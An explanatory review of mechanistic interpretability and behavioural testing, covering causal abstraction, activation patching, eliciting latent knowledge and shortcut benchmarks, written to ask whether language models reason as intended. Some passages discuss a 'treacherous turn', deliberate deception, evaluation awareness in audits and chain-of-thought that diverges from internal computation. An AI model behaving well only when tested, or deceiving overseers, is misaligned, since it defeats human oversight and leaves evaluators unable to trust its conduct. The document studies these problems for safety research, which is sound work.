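# Judging whether language models reason as intended: evidence from inside the models

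## What it means for a model to reason in the intended way

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and the rules it follows come out of that process instead of being written by a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting abilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these mechanisms. People want to use it, among other things, to judge whether a model reached an answer by a method its designers would accept if they understood it, and whether that method will work on questions nobody has tried.

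Suppose a tester asks two programs for every sum of two two-digit numbers, 8,100 in all, and both get every one right. The first program looks up each answer in a table with 8,100 entries. The second adds the units, carries a one if it has to, and adds the tens. More two-digit sums won't help the tester tell the programs apart, because both have already answered all of them correctly. But if the tester asks for 412 + 359, the first program has no entry for it, while the second repeats its steps for the hundreds and gives 771.

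Whether an answer is right, how the program reached it, and whether that method will work elsewhere are separate questions. The test settled only the first. But anyone who had read the two programs could have predicted which one would fail at three digits. Researchers would call the two-digit sums "in-distribution", meaning like the inputs they had already studied, and the three-digit sums "out-of-distribution", meaning systematically different from those inputs.

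Language models are harder to interpret than either program, and they can mix methods. A model might memorise some sums and calculate the rest, or it might add in a way that no school teaches, as researchers have found some models do. An unusual method can still be sound. The concern is shortcuts, rules that give right answers on familiar inputs by using a cue that does not actually determine the answer. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. That cue works well in holiday photographs, but such a model would do badly on fish in an aquarium, where no one is holding them.

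### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically thousands long. These lists pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds one list, called an activation, for each position in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to human readers.

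Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token it scores the tokens so far for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It transforms what is there, and it often seems to be where the model retrieves facts. Both parts add their results to the existing list and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out roughly as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

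h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the activations that enter a layer. The activations at any depth equal the starting lists plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added, so researchers can split the total and examine what each part contributed.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. The model then converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. The numbers that training adjusted, called weights or parameters, stay the same throughout, while the activations are computed anew for each text.

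### Internal reasoning and written reasoning

A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so the model can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. The model can get around this by writing out its working, because each new pass takes in the tokens already written. This text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought, and many current models produce pages of it before they answer. Internal reasoning is the computation in the activations, whether or not the model writes any of it down.

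A model writes out its reasoning by the same process as any other text, one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces the written reasoning to match the internal reasoning. For example, the table program from the addition case could look up its answer and then print a column of digits with the carries marked, without having added the digits.

Experiments show that a model's final answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems. Models of the R1 family gave the right answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases while leaving the error uncorrected in the text, and corrected it in writing less than 6 percent of the time. Another model, Qwen3-4B, recovered from the error in writing in 42.7 percent of cases and reached the right answer with the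 error still in place in a further 20.1 percent. The paper concludes that the models correct the error internally, and rejects the explanation that they had memorised the answers.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three small open models. Depending on the model, 50 to 69 percent of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the researchers' threshold for soundness. The share was highest, at 67.9 percent on average, for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The researchers suspect that the models rely on spurious patterns there. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the text alone whether the models did that or computed the answers properly and wrote them up badly, which the planted-error experiments suggest can happen.

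Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes in model design could also make written reasoning less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra would use "recurrent depth", which would let it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

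### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

To describe internal reasoning, researchers need units smaller than a whole activation. They usually use features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "Texas". Barez and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for calling a pattern a feature. The pattern should predict when the concept is present, and changing the pattern should change the model's behaviour to match.

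Many neurons, which are single numbers in the list, respond to several unrelated things, and this makes them hard to use as features. Chris Olah gives an example in a call for research proposals that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability*. If an auditor found a "female" neuron that excited a "nurse" neuron and inhibited a "doctor" neuron, the auditor would probably conclude that the model was biased. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excited a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it would be much less clear what to conclude. Researchers therefore mostly look for features as directions, which are combinations of many numbers. A popular explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which models represent more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for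 large language models.

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. For example, a circuit for answering "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" might run from a feature for Dallas, through one for Texas, to the answer "Austin". Researchers have several ways to check whether a model contains such a circuit.

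A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information out of a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect activations from many sentences about American cities, label each with the right state, and test whether the classifier can learn to predict the state. If it can, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore count a probe on its own as correlational evidence.

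Causal evidence requires interfering with the model. In ablation, a researcher removes or silences an internal part and checks the effect on the output, such as whether "Austin" disappears without the Texas feature. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. The researcher might run the model on a question about a Californian city, copy the activation from the place where the state seems to be represented, and paste it into the Dallas run. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a closely related swap, in which replacing the "Texas" concepts with "California" ones changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

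A result like that is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but it is far from a full account of the mechanism. Other parts of the model may do the same job in parallel, or take over when a researcher disables the part being studied. An intervention that works on one kind of prompt may also have no effect on another.

### Why researchers want to look inside

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^47 different texts of only ten tokens each, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Testers have to assume that the questions they tried are representative of the rest. Barez and colleagues list several ways this assumption breaks down. For example, test questions leak into the training data, and two models can give the same output for every test input while one relies on a sound method and the other on a brittle shortcut.

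This matters more where errors could do serious harm. Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding a network's mechanisms would justify using AI systems in safety-critical settings. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A sceptic can therefore check whether an explanation meets the definition by testing what it predicts or helps people do.

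A model may also behave well for a reason that will not last. This concern was central to Olah's 2021 proposal. He separated known safety problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe, from unknown ones that nobody thought to test for. He described an extreme case, the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it understands that it is in training, and pursues other goals afterwards. He argued that engineers catch much of what testing misses in ordinary software by reading the code. The parameters of a neural network resemble the low-level instructions of a complicated program, so researchers might catch problems in the same way if they could translate the parameters into algorithms that people understand.

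Researchers had studied the insides of neural networks since the 1980s, and between 2016 and 2019 they used probes to identify many kinds of information in activations. Olah wanted methods that could eventually explain every part of a network, including algorithms nobody expected to find. He acknowledged that no one fully understood any non-trivial network in 2021. The best understood was InceptionV1, an image classifier, with about 30 percent of its neurons explained. The largest circuit anyone had analyzed had around 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model of the time.

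In 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers put the question in more practical terms in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. They want to know whether a model arrives at its outputs "for the right reason", as well as whether the outputs look benign. They hope this knowledge would speed up the search for worrying behaviour, improve oversight during training, and help predict what models do out of distribution. They also ask what would make anyone comfortable widely releasing a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. More laboratory tests of the same sort would offer only weak reassurance.

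The ambition to explain whole networks has since receded. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems directly. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. Researchers can still ask about a model's reasons for a single behaviour without mapping the entire model.

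### Competence and motive

"Intended" covers both competence and motive, which are easy to confuse. A competent model uses a sound method, one that relies on what really decides the question. Carrying the one in addition is sound, but recognising fish in photos by the fingers holding them is not. A model with the intended motive acts for an acceptable reason. In an example from Anthropic, a model may give an answer because it represents the answer as correct, because it represents the user as believing it, or because the answer would please the user in some other way. If the user happens to be right, all three motives produce the same words.

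A model's "motive" can mean an internal factor that determines what the model does, and that its designers would or would not accept in that role. This usage doesn't assume that the model has an inner life. Olah tried to define deliberate deception in this way. In his weaker definition, the model internally represents a statement as false but produces it anyway. In the stronger one, it also represents another participant in the conversation, whom it aims to convince that the statement is true. Both definitions concern the model's activations, and researchers can at least begin to test whether a model meets them.

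A model can reason as intended in one sense but not the other. It may calculate correctly in order to mislead someone, or try to help but rely on a shortcut that fails. A recent example about motive involves evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic scored readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real, but it does show why good conduct in an audit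 is incomplete evidence of its motives, since the model may be behaving well partly because of the audit.

Researchers have gathered evidence on both competence and motive, but competence is easier to study. Someone who knows how addition works can recognise a sound method of adding, even an unfamiliar one. There is often no such standard for judging motives, and Anthropic's researchers concede that many of their own questions about a model's goals and values are vague or ill-defined.

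## What would justify trust in a model's reasoning

Researchers study a model on some inputs and hope to learn what it will do on others. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe a common assumption behind this hope: a model will generalise on a task if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for it. That may be roughly right, but the step from "we understand the mechanism" to "it will generalise" needs four conditions:

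1. The account is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that really produces the outputs.
2. The algorithm it describes is acceptable, because it uses what should decide the question.
3. The model uses the same mechanism on the new inputs.
4. No other mechanism overrides it there.

Suppose researchers conclude that a model sums three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. If the model had instead memorised the sums they tested, their account would be unfaithful, and they would have no reason to expect right answers for larger numbers. Such accounts are easy to get wrong even in good conditions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to recover how it was organised, even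 though they could observe every part of the chip.

An accurate account can also describe a bad algorithm. If the third number was zero in every training question, the model might have learned to add the first two numbers and ignore the third. A complete and correct description of this algorithm would be a good reason not to trust the model.

Even a sound mechanism might not operate on new inputs. Huang and colleagues had a model decide whether a price lies between two bounds. Changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, lowered accuracy. The model might never pass the unfamiliar prices to the mechanism that compares dollars.

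Alternatively, the mechanism might compute the right result while another part of the model pushes the output towards a different one. If a user asks for 1 + 2 + 3 and adds "I think it's 7", a tendency to agree with users might override the correct sum. Huang and colleagues note that outputs depend, to varying extents, on information outside the identified mechanism.

Experiments on familiar inputs can support the claim that an account of a model's reasoning is faithful. They are weaker evidence about which mechanism will operate on unfamiliar inputs. No experiment on the network can show whether the algorithm is good, because that depends on the task.

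### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network follows an algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm has to predict what the network does both normally and when researchers interfere with its internal states. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Their hypothesis is a small algorithm that computes an intermediate value s = a + b and then outputs s + c. They propose a place in the network that might hold s, then test the proposal with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result of each swap.

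Suppose the "base" input is 1, 2, 3, for which the algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. The "source" input is 4, 5, 6, for which s = 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace its s with the source's, we get 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then does the same to the network. She runs it on 4, 5, 6, records the activation in the place that might hold s, pastes it into the run on 1, 2, 3, and lets the network finish. An output of 12 matches the algorithm. An output of 6 would mean that the pasted activation made no difference, and 15 would suggest that it carried the whole answer.

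One success doesn't prove much. We would also get 12 if the network added the last two numbers first and the researcher had swapped that sum, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A source input of 4, 5, 9 separates the two hypotheses: swapping a + b still gives 12, but swapping b + c gives 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = number of swaps where network and algorithm give the same output ÷ number of swaps tested

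*Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper from 2023, treats this score as a measure of approximate fit, since real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Its framework also covers swaps of values spread over many neurons.

Unlike a probe, the test provides causal evidence. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. They also applied interchange interventions to two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model with 88 percent accuracy partly followed the tree-shaped logical algorithm they had proposed, while the model with 46 percent accuracy showed no sign of it. The test can therefore distinguish between networks, at least when researchers look for the algorithm in a fairly restricted way.

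### Finding where a value is stored

To run the test, a researcher has to find where to make the swap. A large network has far too many groups of neurons to try them all, and the value might share its neurons with other values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this sharing in a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both. The network adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero. For the input (0, 1), the neurons hold about −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is about −1.2 and the answer is "false".

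Now suppose a researcher thinks the first neuron stores the first input. She pastes in that neuron's value from the input (1, 1), about 0.60. The answer should become "true", but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and still answers "false". If she first rotates the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and all the swaps work.

Distributed alignment search, which the same paper introduces, learns a suitable rotation automatically. To look for s, the researcher picks a layer and a number of directions, k. The software runs the network on both inputs, rotates the activations, copies k coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish. In symbols:

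h(new) = h(base) + Rᵀ(R h(source) − R h(base))

R is a matrix whose k rows are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying by R gives an activation's coordinates along these directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ converts the difference in coordinates back into a change to the activation. The part of the activation at right angles to the chosen directions stays as it was in the base run. If the network outputs 10 where the algorithm gives 12, the software adjusts R slightly to make 12 more likely, keeping the network's weights fixed. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs the search did not use.

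With this method, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match in a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, for example whether both pairs consist of identical objects. The network compared the objects within each pair separately, as a person might. They also got a perfect score on a language task, for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the place they had found turned out to contain representations of the two words and no separate record of the relation between them. The same could happen with sums, since a place that holds 4 and 5 without having added them will also produce 12 when a researcher pastes its contents into the run on 1, 2, 3.

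Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the three-number sum on a real language model, GPT-2 small, after training it to add numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4 they could locate each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the full sum. In the layers between, (a + b) + c fit better than the other orders of addition, probably because the third number is not yet available when the model processes the second. But even this order fit only partly, and they concluded that the model holds different intermediate quantities for different inputs.

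Even within a single narrow task, a mechanism found in a model on some inputs did not operate on all the others, which weakens the case for assuming that mechanisms generalize across inputs. Pîslar and colleagues suggest describing such a model with several algorithms, each assigned to the inputs it fits. This makes the description more accurate, but the higher the accuracy they require, the fewer inputs they can explain.

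### Many explanations for one network

Even with a perfect score, several explanations may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network might do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it might check for "1 and 0" and for "0 and 1", and output 1 if it finds either.

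The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the activations. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

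The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, which the researchers had expected because such networks have less spare capacity. These are all toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why it would.

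How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all of these explanations give the right answer on all four. The researchers acknowledge the pragmatic view that several explanations are fine as long as they help people predict and control the system. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. But two explanations of a language model may agree on the inputs studied and disagree elsewhere, so someone who wants to know whether the model will generalise has to know which to believe.

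Better tests can rule out some of the candidates. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs and relies on the assumption that the parts of the network outside the explanation don't matter. The 2026 benchmark by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues covers ten systems with known explanations, along with versions with deliberately wrong explanations. Of more than thirty measures, only causal ones reliably distinguished right explanations from wrong ones, and only when they included interventions on the parts that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the irrelevance of the rest of the network as a claim to be tested. Testing it can help show whether another mechanism could override the one under study, although a test on familiar inputs can't exclude a mechanism that becomes active only on unfamiliar ones.

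*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, we may not know where the network represents each variable. Researchers also need to know this if they want to monitor or edit a particular variable.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible mapping, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task.

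The proof works because a network's activations usually preserve enough information to identify the exact input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input, compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm calls for, and select an activation that produces the matching output. In that case the mapping does the reasoning that researchers attribute to the network.

This also works in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", which a good model continues with "Anna". With a neural network as the mapping, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Those models had not learned anything, so they weren't following the algorithm.

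An obvious response is to restrict the mapping, for example to linear functions. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, so they at least distinguished a competent model from a random one. But a restricted search will miss any value that a network stores in a more complicated form. Researchers have found such forms in small networks, though Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no example for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

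Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear mapping can combine two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that separates inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Swapping the property then seems to cause the change in output. The researchers found a mapping through which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, with "the man" leading to "is" and "the woman" to "are". English has no such rule, and there is no reason to think the model follows one.

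Sutter and colleagues also found a more plausible example. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right. If it represents whether to carry a one, then replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear mapping for which swaps of this kind worked well. But when they deleted the two directions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

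This suggests that the model adds without using what the search had found, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Plain rotations are somewhat safer, but they had failed to locate the carry in this model, so the researchers had to use a slightly more flexible mapping. The researchers also proved that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter assumptions.

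Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer another reply: an explanation must predict behaviour on new data. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some mapping fits to it. But people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and we think the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. If the child fails, our explanation was wrong or applied only to a limited range of objects. Geiger and colleagues think that an explanation will pass such tests only if its variables correspond to something native to how the system works.

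Testing mappings on new inputs does catch some of the bad ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. Huang and colleagues provide positive evidence, having used mechanisms found by distributed alignment search to predict errors on altered inputs. But researchers have to decide which new inputs to try. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), the conditions under which researchers learn an abstraction affect how well it generalises, and requiring consistency across every possible environment is computationally infeasible.

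### When nobody can check the answer

Testing a prediction about whether a model will answer correctly requires knowing the correct answer. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center considered what happens when nobody knows it. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the cameras will show after each action it could take. To predict well, the system may need to represent facts that the cameras don't show, including whether the diamond is there. Its owners want to train a "reporter", an additional component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

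The owners can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on these. A direct translator puts into words what the internal state represents about the diamond. A human simulator computes what a person watching the cameras would believe and answers with that. The two give the same answers as long as people's beliefs are correct. But if a thief takes the diamond and places a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

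The owners could stage some thefts and train the reporter to report them. A human simulator can fit these cases too, by modelling a person who knows about the staging. It would still give the wrong answer for a theft that even a well-informed person would miss. Christiano and his colleagues consider a series of more elaborate training strategies and describe how each might still produce a human simulator. They also worry that training could favour a human simulator, because predicting what people think may be easier than translating from a representation very different from human concepts.

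The report is a theoretical argument with no experiments, so it doesn't establish whether, or how often, real training would produce human simulators. It does make a good case that two ways of answering can agree on every question people can check and still differ on the questions people most want answered.

Looking inside might help, because the two reporters use different information. A researcher could change the part of the system's state that represents the diamond and leave alone the part that represents the camera image. This should change the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's. But she has to find those parts first, and the usual methods learn from examples with known answers. If the camera shows the diamond exactly when the diamond is present in those examples, she cannot tell which representation she has found. Staged thefts would separate the two, but she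 would still have to assume that the representation she found also covers kinds of theft nobody thought to stage.

### The case for trusting the record alone

A critic could say that if a model behaves reliably, it is too much to require that we also understand its mechanism before trusting it. We trust surgeons and pilots without examining their neurons, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

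Statistics supports part of this view. Suppose a model correctly answers n questions drawn at random from those it will face in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of making no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 correct answers. The calculation holds whether the model reasons soundly, looks up its answers in a table, or relies on a shortcut. For a well-defined job where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, this bound is enough.

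Mechanistic evidence also has some of the problems that affect behavioural tests. In their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) list poor performance when the data change as the field's main limitation. If explanations have to predict behaviour on new data before we can trust them, they also need a track record.

The statistical argument is weakest in its assumption of a random sample. The measured error rate no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of questions, or if someone deliberately searches for inputs that make the model fail. Geiger and colleagues call such inputs notoriously easy to find for models that do well on benchmarks. A model that recognises when it is being tested might also behave differently in use, even on the same questions. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, testing becomes impractical,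 because the model would have to answer three million questions without a mistake to show an error rate below one in a million.

The comparison with people is less helpful than it looks, because we know a lot about surgeons besides their records. We know roughly what tires them, what they find difficult and what they stand to lose, and we can be confident that irrelevant changes, such as a new wall color, won't make a good surgeon forget how to operate. We lack that background knowledge about language models, which can make mistakes when a lira sign replaces a dollar sign. The critic can fairly respond that people could acquire it through long experience of how models fail, without looking inside them.

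A record of right and wrong answers can't justify trust in a model on questions whose answers nobody can check, because no such record can exist for them. The case for relying on a record is much stronger in ordinary uses, where conditions stay close to those of the tests and people notice mistakes. In those uses, a long record is currently better evidence than any explanation of a large model's mechanisms, because so many explanations can pass the same test.

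## Tests that vary the question and watch the answer

Testers learn more from a model's right answers if they choose questions on which a sound method and a shortcut would give different answers. Behavioural tests use such questions and don't require looking inside the model. The tester keeps the task the same, changes something that shouldn't matter to a competent solver, and looks at which answers go wrong. If the model makes the errors that a particular shortcut would produce, it probably relies on that shortcut or something close to it.

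### Shared words and false inferences

One early test of this kind used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by using the grammar, or by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

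McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models of the time were matching words. In a standard training set, they counted 2,158 examples where word matching gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one, so training would do little to correct a model that relied on it. They tested BERT, a leading model in 2019, and three other models for three versions of this word-matching rule.

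| The first sentence supposedly implies | A case where this fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

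The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the rules gave the right answer for half of them. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model couldn't guess the answer from what was plausible. BERT had scored 84 percent on the ordinary test. On the new pairs where the rules failed, it did far worse than chance, and it got none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

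Low accuracy alone might only mean that the sentences were confusing. People recruited online got only 76 percent right, but they did about equally well on both halves. BERT's errors were almost all in one half, as expected if it was matching words.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, BERT scored close to 100 percent in every category. They then repeated the training with some templates left out, including the one for valid inferences from passive sentences, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". BERT got every such pair wrong. The added examples still included many passives where the inference fails, and the researchers think BERT may have learned to reject passives altogether, which would be another shortcut.

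### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

By 2023, developers were training general-purpose models on so much text that testers could hardly know which questions a model had already seen. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore changed the rules of familiar tasks. One of their eleven tasks was two-digit addition in bases other than ten. Base 9 has no digit 9, so you carry when a column reaches nine. To add 25 and 36, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 62, whereas in base 10 it would be 61.

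When told to work step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 percent of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers asked it which number follows a given one in base 9. It answered 90 percent of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the gap. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. This suggests its skill depended partly on what it had seen in training.

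Accuracy also dropped on the other tasks, by varying amounts. GPT-4 was right 88 percent of the time when judging whether a four-move chess opening was legal. When the knights and bishops were swapped at the start, its accuracy fell to 54 percent, where guessing would give 50, even though it could state where the pieces stood. On logic problems rewritten to contradict common sense, its accuracy fell only from 99 to 83 percent. Models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, and those that were good at the ordinary version tended to be better at the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

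People might also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to hurry, and Wu and colleagues concede that they couldn't make the altered tasks exactly as hard as the originals. When they showed GPT-4 sixteen worked examples first, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent. They stress the gap that remained, but the large improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from lack of practice, since sixteen examples wouldn't be enough to teach addition to a model with no general grasp of it.

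### School mathematics with the details changed

If a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, a 60-minute call costs $31. Anyone who can work this out should also be able to do it with other prices. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 such questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers and gave them to 25 models.

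Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because the originals had leaked into their training data. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87 to 79 percent, while GPT-4o stayed at 95. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers also made the questions longer, for example by adding another price cut and a discount on large bills. With two extra conditions, Gemma2-9B got 42 percent right, while o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, got 94 percent.

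Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the drops, and the variation between sets of questions, as signs that the models were matching patterns from their training. Critics replied that much of this could be noise, because the score on the original 100 questions is itself a sample, and the drops are not statistically significant once the comparison allows for that. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but reject the assumptions. They think a model that really understands a question should get it right whatever names appear in it, so its scores should barely vary between sets.

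The critics seem to be right about the variation. If a model had a 79 percent chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions would vary by about 4 points (one standard deviation), and Gemma2-9B's varied by 3. The variation does show that the model doesn't reason with perfect consistency, but few people would have claimed that a small model did.

The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to noise. The researchers added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such remarks added, accuracy fell from 93 to 77 percent for o1-preview, from 95 to 63 for GPT-4o, and from 81 to 18 for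 Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark didn't help much in most cases.

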